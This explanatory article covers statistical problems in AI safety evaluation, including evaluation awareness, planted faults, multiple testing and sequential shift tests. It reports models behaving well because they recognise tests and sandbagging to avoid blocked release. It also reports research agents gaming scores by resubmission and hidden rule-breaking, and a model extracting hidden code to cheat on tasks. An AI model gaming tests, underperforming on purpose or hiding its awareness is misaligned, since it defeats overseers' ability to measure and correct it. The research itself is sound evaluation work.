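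A model can behave better in tests than earlier models and also be more aware that it is being tested. In its system card, or safety report, for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic also reported that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. These two findings alone do not show how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

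In a September 2025 study of anti-scheming training, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, tried to separate the two. "Scheming" here means secretly working against what users or developers want. The researchers used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. Their tests gave models chances to act covertly, for example by falsifying records, claiming to have finished an impossible programming task, or deliberately doing badly on questions because a high score would have unwelcome consequences.

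Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo said in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, that some of the training at least doubled how often the model mentioned being tested. This happened even though the researchers had removed training examples that contained such remarks.

They then edited the reasoning the model writes before it acts. Covert behaviour increased when they removed passages about being tested. It decreased when they took such passages from the model's reasoning elsewhere and inserted them into reasoning that had not mentioned a test. Awareness of being tested therefore caused some of the good behaviour.

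Neither edit changed the behaviour completely, perhaps because the rest of the good behaviour was genuine. But Hobbhahn also suggests that the model may have had several conflicting goals, or that deleting the visible remarks may have left some hidden awareness in place. The edits therefore do not show how much of the improvement would last outside a test.

OpenAI followed this up in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), which uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how someone will score or supervise a task, whether or not the model thinks it is in a test. During part of o3's training, before any safety training, the model's mentions of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, although none of the training tasks were about alignment. Safety training is therefore not the only source of awareness of being tested, and removing tests from the safety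 training data would not be enough to prevent it.

OpenAI also compared the model from late in that stage with the version it released. In a test that pushed the model to falsify a log, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, a drop far too large to be due to chance. Metagaming in the model's written reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or may have learned not to write down its reasoning about the test. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell these apart.

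Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. In a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% between the same two versions, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The model had information that a high score would prevent its release, and OpenAI thinks this partly motivated its behaviour. A model can also recognise a test but guess wrongly what the testers want. For example, it might follow a dangerous instruction because it assumes obedience will be rewarded. The test could then hide a real improvement in the model's behaviour elsewhere.

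### Awareness that the model does not mention

Counting a model's remarks about tests can miss most of its awareness of being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect, and found a pattern of internal activity in each that separated test prompts from real users' messages. At the point in each model where the pattern separated them best, a random test prompt looked more test-like than a random user message more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness.

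This does not prove that the models understood they were in a test. The test prompts came from standard question sets and the user messages came from real conversations, so the pattern might partly reflect differences in subject or style. The pattern also barely predicted which answers would mention a test. But when the researchers artificially strengthened it in four of the models, mentions of testing generally increased, which suggests the pattern has some connection with awareness of being tested.

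*Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* shows more directly that a model's behaviour can depend on a cue it doesn't mention. The researchers trained models to add type hints, which are harmless labels in program code, more often in test-like settings than in ordinary use. They then replaced passages of the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of testing remained. One model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller model used them 65.3 points more often. The study shows that such a gap can persist without any detectable mention of testing, but because the researchers trained this habit into the models, it doesn't show how common the gap is in other models.

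A developer therefore cannot solve the problem by discarding every transcript in which the model mentions a test. In some of the remaining transcripts, the model may have recognised the test without saying so. The discarded transcripts may also record the most tempting situations, so leaving them out could make the test easier.

### How much of the improvement is real?

Researchers can also weaken the patterns of activity inside a model that are associated with awareness of being tested, while it answers. If the good behaviour disappears, it probably depended on recognising the test. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time in some tests of whether it would misbehave when given the chance. The model was more likely to misbehave when researchers weakened these patterns.

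The effect was smaller in Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic described as well aligned, with a low rate of misaligned behaviour similar to Opus 4.5's. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing awareness led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior". The model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but most other results changed little. Anthropic accepted that Opus 4.6 might therefore be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than its tests suggested.

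Anthropic also offered a more favourable explanation, which is that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. The model may do the same when a real user asks for something suspicious. Suppressing this awareness would then remove a safeguard that also works outside tests, and the resulting misbehaviour would make the model look more dangerous than it is. Mowshowitz replied that this should not be hard to check. One way would be to give the model realistic requests for misuse that contain no other sign of a test, and see whether it becomes suspicious and refuses.

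Another result suggests that some improvements are partly real. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a system card about a model that misbehaved moderately more when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. Its misbehaviour rate was then higher than the normal rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but still lower than that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its improvement over Sonnet 4.5 did not depend entirely on the awareness that the researchers managed to suppress. Suppressing random patterns had much less effect, so general damage to the model was probably not the main cause of the rise. But the same method may leave unspoken awareness largely intact, as Mowshowitz notes of Opus 4.6.

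To measure how much of a fix's effect depends on the model's awareness of being tested, a developer should suppress that awareness in both the original and fixed models. Suppose the original model misbehaves in 10% of tests whether or not its awareness is suppressed, while the fixed model misbehaves in 2% normally and 5% with awareness suppressed. The fix appears to reduce misbehaviour by 8 percentage points, 5 of which remain when awareness is suppressed. That 5-point estimate could be too high if the method suppressed awareness only partly, or too low if it also weakened the model's ability to recognise real misuse.

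Some evaluators have declined to draw a firm conclusion. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator would not assess one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. METR, another evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR answered "Uncertain" when rating its agreement with the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals, partly because artificial temptations reveal less when a model can recognise them.

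More convincing tests would help, but they are difficult to build. Hobbhahn describes a test that involved a successor to one of OpenAI's o4-mini models. The model insisted that the successor had to be GPT-5, so the testers had to rewrite the scenario to fit this false belief. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the plausibility of the task affected models' awareness of being tested more than the realism of the scenario did. Removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated this awareness even in capable models. The developer would still need to check that such changes had removed the awareness and not just the signs of it.

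### Test prompts that differ from real requests

A fix can also work on the test prompts but not on what people ask in real use. Suppose it halves the rate of harmful answers only for requests like those in the test, which make up a tenth of the harmful requests the model receives. If the rate starts at 1% for every kind of request, the test will correctly show a fall to 0.5%, but the overall rate will fall only to 0.95%. If the fix instead halves the rate only for the other nine-tenths, the test will show no change, while the overall rate will fall to 0.55%.

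Kaur compared the wording and meaning of two widely used sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. Most people who talk to a chatbot are not trying to misuse it, so a test of harmful requests should differ from ordinary conversation, which makes this result less worrying. A comparison with real attempts at misuse would be more useful, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of them.

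A test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in real use unless there is some evidence that its prompts resemble real requests. Even a large test might leave out a kind of request that the model fails on. Defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks can also do worse against attackers who adapt to them.

### Checking the test on models with known faults

Medical laboratories check a test by running it on a sample known to contain the disease. The equivalent for a safety test is a positive control, a model known to have the fault the test is supposed to find. If the test misses the fault in that model, a clean result from another model is not reassuring.

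Kaur turns this into a measure of discrimination. Let q₁ be the probability that a test finds harm in an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it finds harm in an acceptable one. When a test finds nothing, the strength of the evidence for safety, in bits, is

|log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]|.

Each bit doubles the odds that the model is acceptable. In the earlier testing campaign, with q₁ at 90% and q₀ at 10%, the 9-to-1 odds equal 3.17 bits. If both are 90%, a clean result provides zero bits because safe and unsafe models are equally likely to pass.

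A test can also flag a model that is safe. Suppose a model fails if the grader flags any of its 520 answers, and the grader's specificity is 98%, meaning it wrongly flags 2% of safe answers. A perfectly safe model would get about 10 false alarms on average, so nearly every model would fail and a failure would be almost no evidence of danger.

Kaur points out that a positive control will overestimate q₁ if the model under test recognises the evaluation but the control does not. Suppose the control gives a q₁ of 90%, but an unsafe model would recognise the test half the time and then behave well. The true q₁ would be 45%. If q₀ stays at 10%, a clean result would favour safety by about 1.6 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

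One control model is also too few to estimate q₁ well. If a test finds the fault in all ten independent control models, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate is only 74%. Showing that the rate is at least 95% would take 59 successes in a row. Estimating q₀ is harder because the tester needs models known to be acceptable. If the tester can only put an upper limit on q₀, using that limit gives a cautious estimate of the test's discrimination.

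A developer can also check whether the test can detect a real improvement. Replacing a random half of the unfixed model's answers with refusals halves its true harm rate, without anyone needing to know which answers were harmful. If the refusals come from the fixed model, the check also covers that model's style of refusing. If the measured harm rate doesn't fall as expected, the test will probably miss a real fix of the same size.

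Further training can change a model's score even when it has nothing to do with safety. Gupta and colleagues trained copies of a small model on harmless but unusual material. After training on unpopular tastes in art and design, 5.88% of the model's coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on toilet-related themes, 4.52% did. Some of those answers may have been truly bad rather than misgraded. A developer should therefore compare a fix with a similar amount of unrelated training, much as a drug trial compares a drug with a placebo. Otherwise, the developer may credit or blame the safety content for an effect that unrelated training would also have had.

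### Are planted faults realistic?

Models with a natural, well-understood fault are hard to find, so researchers usually train a fault into a model deliberately. They call the result a "model organism", after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of such models for comparing detection methods, describes an earlier exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective that other researchers had planted. It also warns that a model that readily discloses its fault is trivial to detect and a poor stand-in for one that hides it.

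*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted biases about characteristics such as race, gender and age in models for medical use, then had an AI agent try to discover them. When the agent could see only a model's answers, it succeeded more often with models that talked more openly about their bias, with a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect. A high detection rate on planted faults may therefore reflect how openly the models talk about those faults more than how good the test is.

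The results also depended on which bias the researchers had planted. Tools for looking inside the model helped the agent find racial bias, but one of them made it worse at finding age bias. Among models with gender bias, one of the tools revealed less about those that had kept more of the original model's conversational quality. A test might likewise miss a naturally occurring fault that does little damage to the rest of a model.

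These limits matter more when a test finds the planted fault than when it misses it. If a test misses a planted fault that the model openly discusses, it is unlikely to find a similar fault that the model conceals. Finding the planted fault shows only that the test can detect a fault of that kind, planted in that way, so the resulting q₁ should be treated as a best case for a natural fault. The developer would get a more realistic estimate by planting the fault at several strengths in models that do not admit to it.

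## What happens when many fixes or many behaviours are tested?

Developers usually run many tests. They may try dozens of training methods and keep the best, check it for many side effects, and repeat the checks after every update. Each extra test increases the chance that noise will produce at least one false positive. The usual corrections reduce this risk but make real changes easier to miss.

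### The best of many fixes looks better than it is

Suppose a developer tries 150 fixes that have no effect and tests each on 3,679 prompts. The true harm rate stays at 1%, so the versions should average about 37 harmful answers each. By chance, the best of the 150 will typically give about 22. The developer would see a drop of two-fifths and wrongly conclude that this fix worked.

Statisticians call this selection bias. If the measurement errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of 150 equally good methods scores on average about 2.6 standard errors above its true value. The excess is about 1.5 standard errors with ten methods and only 3.2 with a thousand. The bias is larger in small tests because their standard errors are larger. With 520 prompts per version, there is a 55% chance that at least one of the 150 useless fixes would produce no harmful answers.

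In a real search some methods are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the methods' true scores vary as much as the measurement errors do, about half of the winner's lead over the average method is real. If they vary three times as much, about nine-tenths is real. It therefore makes sense to choose the highest scorer, but its score will tend to overstate how well it works. Testing the winner again on new prompts gives an unbiased estimate, because the luck that helped it win does not carry over to them.

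### When any one of many candidates can pass

Choosing among many candidates can also let a bad model through a strict release test. Zhang and colleagues simulated a developer searching for a model that passes a non-inferiority test, which a model should pass only if the data rule out too large a loss. Every candidate was unacceptable, with a true loss of 0.0205 against a margin of 0.02, and the developer tested each on 2,048 examples. A single candidate would pass by mistake less than 4% of the time. But when the developer could release any of 100 candidates that passed, they released an unacceptable model in 97.5% of trials.

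Dividing the 5% significance level by the number of candidates, known as the Bonferroni correction, reduced harmful releases to 3.0%. Two other methods also kept harmful releases within the 5% target. The developer can test the candidates in an order fixed in advance and stop at the first failure, or choose one candidate using separate development data and run the final test only on that one.

The 97.5% figure comes from an unfavourable case. The candidates' errors were independent by design, whereas versions of the same model tend to make similar mistakes, which makes it less likely that at least one will pass by chance. The losses were also barely over the margin. The uncorrected search would have released a candidate in about 20% of trials if each had lost 0.025, and in about 0.3% if each had lost 0.03. With a test of this size, an uncorrected search mostly lets through models that are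 slightly worse than the developer meant to allow. A smaller test would let through larger losses.

When the effects of fixes are hard to tell apart from noise, the Bonferroni correction greatly increases the number of prompts needed. For 100 fixes, it lowers the significance level for each from 5% to 0.05%. In the running example, a test of 3,679 prompts per model would then detect a real halving of the harm rate only 21% of the time, down from 80%. Restoring the power to 80% would take about 10,200 prompts for every fix. Screening the fixes on development data and then comparing the best one with the baseline on 3,679 new prompts usually takes fewer prompts.

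The developer can use the final test data only once. If the winning fix fails and the developer adjusts it and tries again on the same prompts, the final test becomes part of the search. Zhang and colleagues require either new data for the second attempt or a plan for repeated attempts that the developer set in advance.

### Failures that disappear without a fix

Developers often test a fix on the prompts that the old model failed, but some of those prompts would get a safe answer the next time even from the old model. Larsen's repeated runs, described in the first section, showed how often a verdict can change when the model stays the same.

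Suppose 0.5% of prompts always draw a harmful answer, another 5% do so one time in ten, and the rest never do. The overall harm rate is 1%. A test of 3,679 prompts would produce about 37 failures, about 18 from the prompts that always fail and about 18 from those that fail one time in ten. If the developer then applies a useless fix and reruns the same 37 prompts, only about 20 will fail, so the fix will appear to have removed nearly half of the failures.

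The total number of failures hasn't changed. About 17 prompts that passed the first time would fail on a second run, but the developer isn't testing them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it affects any group of cases chosen for extreme results. Prompts that the grader wrongly flagged in the first run add to the effect. A developer who tested only prompts that the old model had answered safely would instead see an apparent rise in harm that no update had caused.

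Running both versions again on the chosen prompts solves the problem. In the example, the unfixed model would fail about 20 of the 37 on its second run, so a useless fix would show no advantage.

### A search by automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a search of this size. AI agents looked for training methods that correct bad behaviour in small language models. The work, part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, covered ten faults, including deception, flattery, leaking private information, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

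Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method and trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents could see one another's scores. The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed. The program combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero.

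The agents tried 44 to 221 methods per fault. The best method for each fault closed 26% of the gap for flattery, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). Chen and colleagues report that scores climbed steadily during the search, but a graph of the best score so far can never fall, and it would rise for a while by chance even if every method were useless. The winning scores are also likely to be too high. If the standard error were 2 points, picking the best of 150 equally good methods would add about 5 points, which is a much larger share of the 26% for flattery than of the 96% for reward hacking.

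A benchmark that the agents never saw provides better evidence. For all ten faults, the method that scored highest in the search also beat the original model on this hidden benchmark. If the methods had made no difference there, ten wins out of ten would happen only about once in a thousand times. This is evidence that the methods had a real effect, but it doesn't show how much of the original scores was due to luck. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

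Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so its scores for the chosen methods were no longer unbiased. One of the two further tests used Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to draw out misbehaviour. The researchers had not used Petri results to choose methods in this part of the study, and the chosen methods beat the original models in almost every comparison, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

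The other test applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains held up too. This check is less independent because it reused the hidden benchmark. A method that was chosen partly because it suited those particular questions could have the same advantage on a larger model. In a separate week-long experiment on two much larger models, the agents worked directly towards better Petri scores, so Petri could not be an independent test of those results.

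The study also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who submitted 30 ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result and because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. There were only about four human ideas per fault. If the methods were equally good and the scores equally noisy, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard errors on average.

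Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 records of the agents' work and excluded 2.4% for cheating. One common form was resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. On average, the best of ten scores for the same method would be about 1.5 standard errors above the method's mean score. Other agents built training data that imitated the benchmarks, or hid a step that broke the rules.

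Excluding exact resubmissions does not remove the selection bias. An agent that submits ten slightly different versions of a method, all equally good, gains as much from luck as one that resubmits the same method ten times, and it breaks no rule. The study required agents to describe each method before seeing its score, which stops them from inventing a reason for a success afterwards but doesn't make the score more accurate. Such searches are also cheap, since running an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour the study paid its human researchers.

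### What the capability check could let through

A model can become safer by becoming less useful, so the study also tested general ability, using three benchmarks that covered general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. It disqualified a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval was entirely below the base model's interval on at least one benchmark. As with the no-detected-harm rule described earlier, noise makes this check easier to pass.

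Suppose each benchmark had 500 questions and the base model answered 60% correctly. Each interval would extend about 4.3 points on either side of the measured accuracy, so the intervals would stop overlapping only if measured accuracy fell by more than about 8.6 points. A method that truly lowered accuracy by 5 points on one benchmark would pass about 88% of the time. If it lowered accuracy by 5 points on all three, it would still pass every test about two times in three. The real benchmarks may have been larger or smaller, but the same problem would arise at any size.

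Choosing the method with the best safety score from many candidates makes an undetected loss of ability more likely if methods that sacrifice some ability, for example by making the model refuse more often, tend to score higher on safety. If the check misses moderate losses, it won't rule these methods out, and the chosen method is more likely than an average one to have a loss that the check missed. None of the three benchmarks measures whether the model has started refusing harmless requests.

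A lenient check is reasonable during the search, because a strict one would discard many good methods on noisy evidence. In the example, the lenient check would reject a harmless method less than 1% of the time. But a developer who wants to claim that the final method preserved the model's abilities needs a separate non-inferiority test. Chen and colleagues say in the online summary that the search worked "while largely preserving general capability", but a lenient check can't establish even that modest claim.

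### How corrections for many behaviours hide changes

After choosing a fix, a developer still has to find out what else it changed. If the developer tests 100 behaviours at the 5% level and the fix affected none of them, about five will still appear to have changed. The chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%.

Two common methods limit these errors. Controlling the family-wise error rate limits the chance of even one false positive across all the tests. The Bonferroni correction does this by using a stricter significance threshold for each behaviour, in this case 0.05%. Controlling the false discovery rate is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false positives among the changes the developer reports, so a few are acceptable in a long list.

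The usual way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The developer ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% divided by the number of tests, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. The developer then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and reports that result and every result with a smaller p-value. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.04, and five more above 0.2. The first five limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the developer reports the first four results as changes. With the Bonferroni correction the developer would report only the first, and with no correction the first five.

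The table shows the errors expected under each rule when a fix has changed 20 of 100 behaviours. It assumes independent tests, each with 80% power before any correction.

| Rule | Real changes found, out of 20 | False alarms expected, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Test each behaviour at 5% | 16 | 4 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | about 9 | about 0.4 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | about 4 | 0.04 |

Bonferroni nearly eliminates false alarms but misses 16 of the 20 real changes. It may suit a developer who wants to announce which behaviours a fix improved, because each false positive would be a false claim. It is a bad rule for finding damage, because missing a harmful change is more dangerous than raising a false alarm.

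A second round of testing avoids much of this trade-off. The developer can test all 100 behaviours at the 5% level, which flags about 16 real changes and 4 false ones, and then retest those 20 on new prompts. On average, about 13 real changes and 0.2 false ones would pass both rounds. The second round increases the amount of testing by a fifth. The developer should still treat flagged changes that fail the second round as unresolved, because about three of them will be real.

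When a model has to pass every test, as in the intersection–union test described earlier, the developer doesn't need to correct for multiple testing, and doing so makes a good update more likely to fail. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues with 512 examples per category, the correction cut a good update's chance of passing from 69% to 16% with eight categories, and from 24% to zero with 32.

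### Searching for changes that nobody predicted

Checking a list of behaviours can only find changes in behaviours that someone thought to list. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to propose what has changed and then tests each proposal statistically.

The researchers first group prompts on similar subjects, then divide each group into two sets. The original and altered models answer the same prompts. A language model reads 20 answers from each version to prompts in the first set and writes a hypothesis about how they differ. A second language model receives that hypothesis and a single answer from the other set, without knowing which version wrote it, and scores how well the answer fits each version. The researchers call the hypothesis validated if the scores separate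 the two versions better than guessing, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%. The test uses separate prompts because a difference that arose by chance in the first set should not reappear in the second.

The researchers applied this to three altered models. Developers had trained the first on a stronger model's written reasoning (distillation). The researchers had changed ten facts in the second by editing its weights (knowledge editing). Developers had tried to remove knowledge of Harry Potter from the third (unlearning). The prompts came from three collections: prompts about personality and values (Persona), the openings of encyclopedia sentences (BOLD), and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table gives the average number of validated hypotheses over three runs.

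| Change to the model | Persona, out of 135 | BOLD, out of 50 | TruthfulQA, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | fewer than 1 |

Some of the changes would have been hard to predict. One of the ten edits made Tirana, the capital of Albania, the answer to a question about where someone died. The edited model kept bringing up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, even when the prompt was about entertainers. It also became more likely to justify deception. On an ordinary yes-or-no test using the Persona statements, the probability of agreeing had shifted by only about 0.015 on average. The model that had unlearned Harry Potter more often left sentences unfinished or gave vague and incorrect details about unrelated subjects.

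A validated hypothesis can contain false details. Pope and colleagues explain that many hypotheses combine several differences, and the whole statement passes if it helps to tell the two models apart, so an inaccurate detail can pass alongside an accurate one. The false discovery rate applies to whole hypotheses and doesn't limit the number of false details within them. The number of hypotheses validated also depends on which model does the scoring. With a different scoring model, the average number validated for knowledge editing fell from about 29 per collection to 14.

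To check that the method could find real differences, they instructed a model to adopt each of 36 known traits, such as narcissism or an interest in music. In every run, at least one hypothesis from prompts about other traits identified the assigned trait. That criterion is lenient, because each run had up to 35 chances to succeed. If the judge that compared hypotheses with traits wrongly reported a match 5% of the time, a run with no correct hypothesis would still count as a success about 83% of the time. On average, 65% of the prompt groups about other traits led to the assigned trait, which is more convincing evidence. For one trait, opposition to LGBTQ rights, only 10% did, perhaps because the model was reluctant to express it.

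The evidence that the method avoids false alarms is less direct. None of the 135 hypotheses passed for unlearning on the Persona prompts, which Pope and colleagues cite as a sign that the method does not produce false differences. But the unlearned model did differ from the original, so this result could also mean that the method missed small changes. Comparing two sets of answers from the same model, as Kaplan did, would be a clearer check.

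The paper's power calculations show how much harder the correction makes it to detect a real change. Separation is the chance that the scoring model scores a random answer from the right version higher than one from the other version, so 50% is guessing. Detecting 62% separation with 80% power takes 144 scored answers at the ordinary 5% level, but 412 at the strict level that applies to the first discovery among 135 hypotheses. The unlearning tests used 400. By the same formula, they would have had only about a 5% chance of detecting a lone change that gave 55% separation. The method also samples typical answers, so it may miss rare failures and those that only a deliberate attack would produce.

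### Checking a model again and again

A developer or regulator may want to keep testing a model after release, in case an update changes its behaviour. Ordinary significance tests are not designed for repeated checks. Suppose the model has not changed, and a tester runs a two-sided 5% test on all the data so far each time another tenth comes in, stopping at the first significant result. The false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 19%, and it keeps rising with more checks.

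*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this problem by working like a series of bets. The tester sends the same prompt to the original model and the current one, and a program scores each answer between 0 and 1 on a quality such as toxicity. The tester starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the two sets of scores will differ in a particular way.

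A small neural network sets each bet by turning each answer's score into a number between −0.5 and 0.5. The tester's money is multiplied by 1 + a − b, where a is the network's number for the original model's answer and b is its number for the current model's answer. Suppose the network gives +0.2 to a polite answer and −0.2 to a toxic one. If the original model is polite and the current one is toxic, the money is multiplied by 1.4. If the original is toxic and the current one is polite, the money is multiplied by 0.6. If both are polite or both are toxic, the amount stays the same. After each round, the network trains on all the results so far to improve its later bets.

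If the model has not changed, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the bet is fair. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. The tester can therefore check after every answer and raise the alarm at $20 without exceeding a 5% false positive rate. If only the current model's answer is toxic on 10% of prompts, and only the original's is on 4%, a tester using the bet above would reach $20 after about 230 prompts on average.

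The tester can also set a tolerance for small changes. The test then divides the money by a fixed amount after each prompt, so the money grows only if the models differ enough to offset this reduction. In the example, a tolerance of 0.01 would raise the average number of prompts from about 230 to about 930.

Richter and colleagues first tried the test without a tolerance. They removed the safety training from three open models in stages and compared each stage with the original. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions nearly 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. When they compared each model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%, but they ran that comparison only 24 times per model. That means at most one false alarm per model, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%, so the assurance that false alarms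 are rare comes mainly from the mathematics behind the test.

They then trained one of the models, Llama 3, on five sets of unrelated tasks, and all five versions became more toxic. The test detected all five in every run with a low tolerance and none with a high tolerance. For one version, 3 of 24 runs raised an alarm at two settings where the tolerance was above the estimated size of the change. If the true false positive rate were 5%, three or more alarms in 24 runs would happen about 12% of the time, so this is not strong evidence against the guarantee. The alarms may also have been correct, because the method for estimating the size of a change is biased, and in a separate check the estimates for altered models kept rising as the researchers added data.

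The tolerance is hard to choose because it measures how well a neural network can tell two sets of scores apart, which can't easily be converted into extra harmful answers per thousand. Richter and colleagues suggest basing it on a familiar difference, such as the effect of changing the model's sampling settings. An alarm also doesn't show whether the model became better or worse. In one of their tests, the alarm correctly detected a change when the new model was much better at translation.

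The 5% guarantee covers one test of one updated model, however often the tester checks the result. With 20 harmless updates and a new test for each, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 64%. The tester can divide the 5% among the updates in advance, as Zhang and colleagues recommend for repeated releases. Dividing the 5% equally among 20 updates would raise the threshold for each test from $20 to $400, and a steady bet would need about twice as many prompts to reach it.

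### Why silence does not mean that nothing changed

The betting test starts from the null hypothesis that the model has not changed by more than the tolerance. If the test reports no change, that means only that the evidence against this hypothesis is still too weak. The test is guaranteed to detect a larger change eventually, given an unlimited supply of prompts and a network that learns well enough. After 2,000 prompts, it still missed about a fifth of the least altered models, even though the researchers had deliberately made them less safe.

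Rare behaviour can take much longer to detect. Suppose an update raises the rate of harmful answers from 0.5% to 1%. Even a tester who knew the best bet from the start would need about 3,500 prompts on average to reach $20, and the network has to learn that bet from the data. If the alarm had not gone off after 2,000 prompts, that would be only weak evidence that the harm rate had not doubled.

The test can also detect only changes that the scoring program measures, on the prompts that the tester sends. A toxicity score would not show that a model had become more deceptive. Richter and colleagues say that the test is not designed to detect isolated changes such as backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, the altered model can give the same answers as the original, and the test would not detect the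 change however long it ran.

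## What does a conservative standard do to a safety claim?

People use "conservative" for standards that err in different directions. Statisticians call a test conservative if it requires strong evidence to reject the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that a safety fix changed nothing, the test requires strong evidence of a change. Safety evaluators usually call a standard conservative if it requires strong evidence that a model is safe.

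The two meanings of "conservative" agree when a developer tests whether a fix improved safety, because a strict significance level makes a useless fix less likely to pass. They conflict when the developer tests whether an update damaged safety. Suppose an update raises the rate of harmful answers from 0.5% to 1%, and the developer compares 3,679 answers from each version. At the 5% significance level, the test misses the damage 20% of the time. Tightening the level to 1% is conservative in the statistician's sense, but the test then misses the damage 44% of the time.

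### One test, three readings

METR (2026) faced this problem in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one software task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

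| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | Uncertainty | Cautious for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | A claim of ability |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Neither claim |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure | A claim of low risk |

Someone who claims that the model can do long tasks should count cheating as failure, because cheating does not show that the model could have solved the task itself. If the claim is instead that the model is too weak to be dangerous, cheating should count as success, because the model might have succeeded without it. Similarly, under METR's standard rule, a cautious claim of ability would use the lower end of the confidence interval, 5 hours, while a cautious claim of low risk would use the upper end, at least 40 hours.

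Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, so this compromise was less neutral than it looks. The upper end of the interval rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible, but based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Quoting the 11.3-hour figure as proof of low risk would therefore misrepresent METR's reasoning.

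The choice of rule matters less when every option leads to the same conclusion. In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to 3 hours 50 minutes, and also removing seven flawed tasks raised it to 5 hours 15 minutes. METR judged the risk to be low in every case. A developer can likewise score a test under both rules, and needs to defend the choice only if the verdict changes.

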